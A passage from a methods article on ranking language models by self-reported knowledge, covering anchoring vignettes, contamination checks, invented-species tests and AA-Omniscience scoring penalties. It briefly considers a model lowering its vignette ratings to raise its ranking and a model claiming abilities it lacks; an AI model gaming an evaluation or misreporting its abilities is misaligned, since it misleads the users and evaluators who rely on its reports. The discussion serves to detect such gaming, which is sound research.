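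- **Wording.** Some paraphrases might say that a system "cannot name" the toxin genes, and others that it "answers incorrectly when asked" about them.
- **Name.** The fictional system can have no name, a neutral label such as "System 4", or an invented product name.
- **Kind.** The character can be a language model or a person who answers from memory. A model might consider the same list of abilities impressive in a student and poor in an AI system.

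A change that affects all models equally is harmless if they all receive the same version. If calling the character a person instead of an AI system raises both A's and B's ratings by 0.40 units, the gap between them stays the same. But if it raises only A's, the size of the gap depends on an arbitrary choice.

The comparison between a person and an AI system also bears on response consistency. If a model trained to be modest rates AI systems lower than people with the same abilities, its modesty may extend to AI in general. Vignettes about AI systems would then capture some of the training's effect, which vignettes about people would miss.

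### Vignettes in the training data

A language model may have seen a vignette before, along with its intended rank or people's typical ratings. It could then repeat what it learned instead of applying its own thresholds. If several models did this, their vignette ratings would agree more than their thresholds do, and the adjustment would correct too little.

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, studied this problem with four well-known questionnaires on personality, values and morality. When they removed an important word from each question, 21 models filled it in correctly 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. When the models had to reproduce a question from its number in the questionnaire, their versions were on average no closer to the original than a short definition of the trait.

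The models were much better at naming the trait that each question measured, with an average score of 0.94 out of 1. When Han and colleagues asked them to choose answers that would produce a particular score on a five-point scale, GPT-5 missed the target by only 0.10 points on average, while random answers would miss by 1.73. Han and colleagues treat both abilities as signs of contamination, but a model could do either just by understanding the questions. The missing-word test is better evidence of memorisation, though a model can sometimes guess the word from context.

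To account for guessing, researchers could remove a word from each vignette and from a new paraphrase of it. If a model correctly fills in 70% of the missing words in the originals but only 40% in the paraphrases, the originals were probably in its training data. Newly written vignettes should pass this test until someone publishes them, so researchers who want to reuse a set should keep some of it private.

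A model that can hit a target score can also raise its adjusted level without changing its self-report, by rating the fictional systems lower. Researchers can check for this by telling the model in some conversations that they will use its ratings to rank models. If its vignette ratings are lower in those conversations, the ratings aren't a reliable measure of its thresholds. Presenting each vignette in its own conversation, with no mention of a ranking, makes the model less likely to lower its ratings in this way.

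### Separating thresholds from self-perception

In the earlier matching example, B answered "extensive" more readily than A by 1.41 error units. This gap combines differences in their thresholds and in their self-perception bias. If both assumptions hold, the vignettes show how much of the gap comes from thresholds.

Let $\tau^s_i$ be the threshold that model $i$ uses for itself and $\tau^v_i$ the one it uses for vignettes. The self-report gap $G$ and the vignette gap $V$ are

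$$G = (\tau^s_A - \tau^s_B) + (b_B - b_A), \qquad V = \tau^v_A - \tau^v_B$$

Now let $\ell_i = \tau^v_i - \tau^s_i$ be a model's leniency towards itself, meaning how much lower its threshold is for itself than for others. Subtracting $V$ from $G$ gives

$$G - V = (b_B - b_A) + (\ell_B - \ell_A)$$

Suppose the vignette gap is 0.90, in the same units as the 1.41. The remaining 0.51 is about 7 percentage points on the test, at the earlier rate of 0.07 units per point. It could mean that B overestimates its knowledge more than A does, or that response consistency fails and B rates itself more leniently.

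The remainder is less certain than either gap. If each gap has a standard error of 0.20, the remainder's standard error is 0.28 and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 1.06, so the true remainder might be zero. An unreliable knowledge test could also produce a remainder of this size by itself.

The lower threshold provides a partial check on whether the remainder is real. B's self-perception bias affects both thresholds equally when the researcher compares the same subjects, so it should leave a remainder of 0.51 at the lower threshold too. The self-report gap there was 1.03 in the earlier example, so the vignette gap should be 0.52. If it is 0.90 instead, the remainder is only 0.13, and self-perception bias can't explain both results. This is the weaker test from the English survey, applied to two models. Passing it doesn't prove response consistency, because B could be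 equally lenient towards itself at both thresholds.

A third measurement can separate the two explanations. It adapts the experiment in which Kapteyn and colleagues had people rate descriptions of themselves. For each subject, the researcher asks the model whether it can answer each of a list of specific items, then tests it on them. The researcher then writes two new vignettes, one about a fictional system that can do everything the model claimed it could do and one about a system that can do only what the model did in the test. The model rates both in fresh conversations, without knowing that they describe it.

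Suppose A answers "extensive" 10% of the time about itself and about each of the two descriptions. The table shows what to expect from B under each explanation.

| What B rates | If B overestimates its knowledge | If B is more lenient towards itself |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 55% | 55% |
| A system with the abilities B claimed | 55% | 35% |
| A system with the abilities B showed | 35% | 35% |

If B overestimates its knowledge, it claims abilities it doesn't have, and it rates another system with the same claimed abilities as highly as it rates itself. If B is only more lenient towards itself, it claims the right abilities but rates them lower when they belong to another system. Results between these two patterns would indicate a mixture of overestimation and leniency.

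People may recognise a description of themselves, or their health may change between interviews, but a fixed model in a fresh conversation has neither problem. However, the items must cover the subject well, and B must answer questions about single items candidly. A model trained to sound capable might also claim that it can name the toxin genes when it can't, which would look like self-perception bias.

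To check this, the researcher could give the model the factual questions, let it decline to answer, and deduct points for wrong answers. If B claims an ability but then declines to answer, the claim probably doesn't reflect what it expects to get right.

### When not to adjust

Researchers should make these checks on subjects for which they have factual tests before they adjust self-reports on any others. Each of the following results is a reason not to adjust:

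- The adjustment doesn't bring the models' self-reports closer to their measured knowledge. For two models, it helps only if the vignette gap has the same sign as the self-report gap and is less than twice as large. With a self-report gap of 0.20 and a vignette gap of 0.90, adjusting would replace an error of 0.20 with one of 0.70 in the opposite direction.
- An instruction to be modest or to impress changes self-ratings much more than vignette ratings in one model but not in the other.
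- A model often puts nested vignettes in the wrong order, or the models space them very differently.
- A new paraphrase, name or kind of character changes the gap between the models by about as much as the gap itself.
- A model fills in missing words much better in the original vignettes than in paraphrases, or lowers its vignette ratings when told about a ranking. New vignettes may solve the first problem.
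- The vignette gap is too small to matter. Bialo (2021), in *Using Differential Item Functioning and Anchoring Vignettes to Examine the Fairness*, found that vignettes changed which questions about students' motivation showed differential item functioning, but all the effects were negligible, both before and after the adjustment. In such a case, adjusting mostly adds the random error in the vignette ratings.

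An adjustment that passes these checks on one kind of subject may still fail on another. Before adjusting self-reports on a new kind of subject, researchers should write factual questions about a small random sample of those subjects and use them to repeat at least the comparison with measured knowledge.

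## Scoring and ranking models

A leaderboard scores each model's answers and ranks the models by score. When the answers are self-reports of knowledge, the formula usually gives each category a fixed number of points, so models that know the same amount get different scores if they use different words for it. LLM-BioEval, the public website of the bacteria study, has two rankings with this problem. One is based on models' ratings of species that don't exist, and the other on how closely their ratings of real species match the number of web pages about each species.

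### Two hundred species that don't exist

Münch and colleagues made up 200 names, 50 by each of four recipes.

| Recipe | Example |
|---|---|
| Two English words | Amber Field |
| Two Latin-sounding words | *Solispira lumina* |
| Real genus, invented species | *Mycobacterium ferrum* |
| Invented genus, real species name | *Temporibacter coli* |

Nobody can know anything about these species, so NA is the right answer for every model. The test therefore has an answer key, which self-reports otherwise lack.

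With Template 3, the most detailed of the three prompts, the share of names for which a model claimed some knowledge ranged from 0.5% to 92% across the 57 models. Münch and colleagues report that gpt-5-nano did best, with a single false claim, and llama-3.2-3b-instruct did worst. If "limited" doesn't count as a claim, the range is 0% to about 65%.

The website also gives each answer points: 3 for NA or a refusal, 2 for limited, 1 for moderate and 0 for extensive. A model's score is its average over the names. Each step up the scale costs one point, so we can also write the score as

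$$S = 3 - h_1 - h_2 - h_3$$

where $h_1$ is the share of names for which the model claims at least limited knowledge, $h_2$ the share for which it claims at least moderate knowledge, and $h_3$ the share it rates "extensive". Only $h_1$ depends on whether the model claims to know the species at all. The other two depend on which word it uses for the claim.

Suppose models A and B both mistake every invented species name for that of a species they know slightly. A describes slight knowledge as "limited", and B describes it as "moderate". Model C usually recognises that an invented name is unfamiliar, but answers "extensive" when it doesn't.

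| Model | NA | Limited | Moderate | Extensive | False claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.0 |
| B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.0 |
| C | 60% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 1.8 |

A and B make exactly the same mistakes, yet their scores differ by one point on a three-point scale. A also ranks above C, although A was wrong about every name and C was right about most of them. That order could be defended on the grounds that falsely claiming extensive knowledge does more harm than falsely claiming limited knowledge, but only if "limited" and "extensive" mean the same thing in both models.

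Another problem is that the overall ranking averages each model's scores across the templates. Template 1 doesn't offer NA, so a model that follows its instructions can score at most 2 there and 2.67 overall. A model that ignores the instructions and refuses can score 3. The article describes runs with Templates 1 and 2 for only some models, so the other models' averages may rest on Template 3 alone.

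### Counting any claim as false

The share of false claims, $h_1$, is a better basis for a ranking. It depends on one threshold instead of three, and A and B get the same result. Template 3 also has an explicit instruction to answer NA if a name isn't a real species, which is clearer than anything it includes about "moderate".

Models can still differ in where they place the threshold. Someone who knows a lot about *Mycobacterium*, the genus that includes the cause of tuberculosis, might reasonably claim limited knowledge of the invented species *Mycobacterium ferrum*. In the threshold model, a language model with its threshold at the average perceived level of the invented names will make false claims about 50% of them. Another that perceives the names in the same way but has a threshold one error unit higher will make false claims about 16%.

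The test also doesn't penalize answering NA, so a model that always did so would come first. Gpt-5-nano, which did come first, also answered NA for about twice as many *real* species as most other models did. It may therefore have won partly because it is more likely to answer NA in general.

Using both kinds of name would help to separate caution from the ability to recognise invented names. Let $H$ be the share of real species for which a model claims some knowledge and $F$ the share of invented ones. The difference

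$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

doesn't depend on the threshold, provided that the model's perceived levels vary equally for both kinds of name. Suppose one model claims to know 90% of the real species and 30% of the invented ones, and another claims 60% and 5%. The second looks far better on invented names alone, but their values of $d'$ are 1.81 and 1.90, almost the same. They separate real names from invented ones about equally well, and the second is simply more cautious.

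This measure tests whether a model can tell which species exist, not how much it knows about them. The real species also need to be ones the models could plausibly have encountered, since NA is an honest answer for a species missing from the training data.

### Agreement with search counts

For real species, LLM-BioEval ranks models by what Münch and colleagues call web alignment, the rank correlation with Google results mentioned earlier. It was 0.704 for gpt-4 and 0.362 for gpt-4o-mini. The researchers code limited, moderate and extensive as 1, 2 and 3 and exclude NA answers. The search counts range from 4 for *Qipengyuania xiamenensis* to 118 million for *Escherichia coli*.

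Thresholds alone can change such a correlation. Imagine a model that orders all species exactly by their search counts but uses only two categories, with "extensive" for the top share $p$ and "limited" for the rest. If we put the species' ranks on a scale from 0 to 1, their variance is $1/12$. The variance of the two-category rating is $p(1-p)$, and the covariance between rank and rating is $p(1-p)/2$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

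$$\rho = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

This is 0.87 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.52 when $p$ is 0.1. Two models could therefore both know the order of the species perfectly but differ by 0.35 because one uses "extensive" only for the top tenth.

With more categories, the highest possible correlation is

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - \sum_k p_k^3}$$

where $p_k$ is the share of species in category $k$. Three equal categories allow 0.94.

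Different rating thresholds can't explain most of the 0.34 gap between the correlations of gpt-4 and gpt-4o-mini, although Münch and colleagues attribute gpt-4o-mini's low correlation largely to its 1,391 "extensive" ratings. A model that ordered the species perfectly and rated 35.8% of them "extensive", gpt-4o-mini's share, would have a correlation of at least 0.83, however it divided the others between "limited" and "moderate". With gpt-4's share of 2.9%, the maximum is about 0.88. (Both figures ignore NA answers, but allowing for them changes little.) The two models could therefore have reached similar correlations, so gpt-4o-mini's ratings must also follow the order of the search counts much less closely than gpt-4's.

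Some of the gap may come from the treatment of NA. Gpt-4 gave that answer unusually often, and every NA removes a species from its correlation. If gpt-4 tended to answer NA for confusing names, the calculation left out many species it would have misplaced. Scoring all models on the same species would prevent this, either by treating NA as the lowest category or by using only species that every model rated. To reduce the effect of thresholds, researchers could use a polyserial correlation, which estimates the correlation between the counts and the hidden level behind the categories. It assumes that the hidden level and the suitably transformed counts are jointly normal.

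These corrections would rank models more fairly on how well they judge a species' fame. The tests of name recognition showed that this is different from how well models judge their own knowledge.

### Choosing between two subjects

A researcher can avoid category words by asking a model which of two subjects it knows more about. A standard model for such choices is

$$P(s \text{ over } t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(k_s - k_t)}}$$

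where $k_s$ and $k_t$ are the model's perceived knowledge of subjects $s$ and $t$. There are no thresholds in this equation, but there is no overall level either. Adding 10 to the model's perceived knowledge of every subject leaves all its choices unchanged, so the choices can't show that one model knows more than another.

Paired comparison works for ranking models when somebody else compares them, but self-reports have no judge who sees what both models know. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses paired comparison in GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional tasks. A language model judges two models' work on the same task without knowing which models produced it, and many such judgements put all the models on one scale. The judgements determine only the differences between models, so the company fixes the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600.

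Researchers can compare how well each model's order of subjects matches its own test scores. This would rank models by self-knowledge, so a model with low scores could come first if it ordered the subjects accurately. Asking about every pair of 100 subjects takes 4,950 requests, or 9,900 if the researcher asks about each pair in both orders, but a random sample of pairs would usually be enough.

Asking in both orders matters because a model may favor whichever subject comes first. Artificial Analysis's AA-Symmetry test checks whether a model's decision stays the same when the options change order, when their wording changes, or when the question is negated. For pairs of subjects, the negated question would be which one the model knows *less* about.

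A fictional system could replace the missing judge. The researcher would describe what this system knows about *Bacillus cereus* and ask each model whether it knows more than that. If all models understood the description the same way, their answers would be comparable without any categories. But with people, direct comparisons worked less well than separate ratings, and nobody appears to have tried them with models for this purpose.

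### Answering or passing

Factual questions that a model may decline to answer also avoid category words. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a large test of this kind for Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Another language model graded each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

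If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of replies in these four groups, the main score is

$$100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, and passing scores zero. The paper also reports accuracy, which is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, and a hallucination rate, $i/(p+i+a)$, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get right.

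The next table shows three models from the original test. The shares of wrong answers, and the scores of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 did, but it ranks higher because it passed far more often. This ranking makes sense for someone who needs to rely on every answer a model gives, but the score does not measure how much each model knows.

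Whether a model passes also depends on its threshold, which is how confident it must be before it answers. Suppose three models have identical knowledge of 1,000 questions and differ only in their thresholds. They have a 95% chance of being right on each of 300 questions, a 60% chance on each of another 300, and a 10% chance on each of the remaining 400.

| When the model answers | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Score |
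|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 50.5% | 100% | 1 |
| When the chance is 60% or more | 46.5% | 25% | 33 |
| When the chance is 95% | 28.5% | 2% | 27 |

The model that always answers has the highest accuracy, the most cautious one has the lowest hallucination rate, and the one in between has the highest score. All three measures therefore depend on both how much a model knows and how cautious it is.

The penalty determines when a model should answer. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points and a right one earns 1, answering is worthwhile when the chance $q$ of being right satisfies

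$$q - \lambda(1-q) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. But Jackson and colleagues didn't mention the penalty in their prompt. They only told the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A model that declines to answer when it has a 60% chance of being right is following that instruction, but it scores lower on average than if it had answered. Stating the scoring rule in the prompt would give all models the same threshold for answering, though they could still misjudge their chances of being right.

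Grading also depends partly on wording. In one example from the grader's instructions, a model says it doesn't know who first proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reply counts as not attempted, even though Ginet is correct. A model that habitually hedges will therefore lose credit for some right answers and avoid the penalty for some wrong ones.

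Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that a model that passed on every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth out of 36. Even the model that passed most often attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers.

### What the choice of penalty does to the current ranking

The company introduced a new version of the test in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. The new version has 3,000 questions, and its scores aren't comparable with scores from the old version.

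On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, a different model leads on each measure. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score (54), followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46). Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%). Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%), followed by Gemini 4 Carbon (11%).

These figures imply that Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, while Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and about 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 therefore knew more of the answers but guessed much more often. If the penalty were halved, as Jackson and colleagues suggested, the two would score about 57 and 56, which is a tie given the rounding. With an even smaller penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 would lead.

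The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the model is used. A wrong answer does little harm if someone checks every answer, but a wrong drug dose that nobody checks could seriously harm a patient. A leaderboard could show the ranking at several penalties or let readers choose their own.

Artificial Analysis avoids the single penalty in its overall Intelligence Index by counting accuracy and the absence of hallucination separately, with weights of 10% and 5%. Oddly, a model that abstained on every question would earn 5 of the 15 available points, the same as a model that guessed on every question and got half of them right.

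To measure knowledge alone, a researcher can require an answer to every question, as the bacteria study did for traits. This prevents a model from improving its result by skipping hard questions, but the researcher can no longer tell whether the model knew it was guessing.

### Psychometric proposals for leaderboards

Even a leaderboard based on factual questions has to combine them somehow, and most take a plain average. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, objects that an average treats all questions as interchangeable. He proposes statistical models from educational testing, such as

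$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - d_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the ability of language model $i$, $d_j$ the difficulty of question $j$, and $a_j$ its sensitivity, meaning how sharply it separates able from less able respondents. Researchers can use the estimates to remove questions that tell them little, and questions that better models get wrong more often. Ability then also has a scale with equal intervals, which a count of right answers lacks.

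In this equation, difficulty alone doesn't change the ranking if every model answers every question, although Federiakin writes that right answers to harder questions should count for more. When all questions are equally sensitive, two models with the same number of right answers get the same ability estimate, whichever questions they got right. The ranking can differ from a ranking by number of right answers only when sensitivities differ, because the estimate depends on the sum of $a_j$ over the questions a model answered correctly. Difficulty does matter when models answer different questions.

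These methods need results from many models, whereas an average can be computed for one. They also wouldn't solve the threshold problem for self-reports. If we treated each invented species as a question and NA as the right answer, $\theta_i$ would combine a model's ability to recognise invented names with its readiness to answer NA.

Federiakin's other criticism, which applies more directly, is that test developers define what they want to measure and then rule out other explanations for the results, while benchmark developers mostly collect many questions and hope to cover the field. A ranking based on self-reports needs such a definition more than most, because it could rank models by knowledge, caution or self-knowledge.

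A single ranking may also be a poor guide to which model is best for a particular use. In the original AA-Omniscience results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science.

### What to publish with a ranking

Researchers who do rank models by self-reports should publish enough for readers to see how far the order depends on thresholds:

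- The number of times each model gave each answer, including NA, refusals and unreadable replies, separately for each kind of subject.
- The exact prompt, with the model version, the date and the settings.
- The results under at least two or three rubrics. If researchers later change the rubric, the new results need a table of their own, just as the two versions of AA-Omniscience do.
- Each model's vignette ratings and the outcome of the checks on them, even if the researchers decided not to adjust.
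- A range of ranks for each model instead of a single place.

Researchers can calculate the ranges by drawing a new set of subjects at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and ranking all the models on it. After 1,000 draws, a model's range is the middle 95% of its ranks. For the invented species, each draw should include 50 names from each recipe.

Close ranks are often uncertain. On the 200 invented names, gpt-5-nano missed one and gpt-5 missed five. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise about one time in eight or one time in five, depending on whether gpt-5 also missed the name that gpt-5-nano missed. In the new version of AA-Omniscience, the standard error of Claude Fable 5.1's score is about 1.5 points, so its 2-point gap to Claude Opus 5.5 may also be due to chance.

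Such ranges don't cover differences in thresholds, which need to be checked separately. The next table shows hypothetical results for three models on invented names.

| Model | At least limited | At least moderate | Extensive | Score (3 to 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 2% | 0% | 2.88 |
| Q | 30% | 20% | 5% | 2.45 |
| R | 45% | 5% | 0% | 2.50 |

P has the lowest figure in every column or ties for it, so it comes first under any scoring that gives fewer points for stronger claims, whether the points are 3, 2, 1 and 0 or 10, 9, 2 and 0. The order of Q and R depends on the column, because Q makes fewer false claims than R but more of them are strong. The leaderboard should put Q and R in the same group, although the score places R slightly ahead.

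P's lead over Q might still reflect a higher threshold for claiming any knowledge. In error units, the lead is

$$\Phi^{-1}(0.30) - \Phi^{-1}(0.10) = 0.76$$

Suppose we estimate from vignettes about systems with very little knowledge that P's threshold is 0.4 units above Q's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.7. P would still rank above Q at every value in the interval. If the interval reached 1.0, the two models would belong in the same group. The comparison depends on the vignettes, so if they failed the checks in the previous section, researchers should treat the order of P and Q as unknown.

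### Whether self-reports belong in a ranking

The case for leaving self-reports out is strong when a factual test exists, because the test measures knowledge directly. Self-reports are also easier to manipulate. A developer could move a model up the invented-species ranking by training it to answer NA more often, without making it better at recognising species. Raising a score on private factual questions is harder, because the model has to answer more of them correctly.

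The main argument for keeping self-reports is that people use them. Someone who asks a chatbot whether it knows much about a drug may act on the reply, and will probably never see a benchmark. If one model is 90% accurate on subjects where it reports "extensive" knowledge and another is only 70% accurate, that person needs to know. Self-reports are also easy enough to collect for thousands of subjects that have no test, such as bacteria with sparse records.

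This argument supports publishing self-reports, but not adding them to a score for knowledge. A leaderboard can rank models by measured knowledge and also show how accurate each model is within each of its own self-report categories, so that readers can interpret a label such as "extensive" for a particular model. For subjects without a test, asking factual questions about a small random sample of them would give a better ranking than collecting self-reports on all of them.

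Invented subjects are an exception, because the right answer for every model is that it doesn't know them, so any claim to know one is an error. Ranking models on these subjects is reasonable if the ranking counts every such claim as false and also shows how often each model claims to know real subjects.
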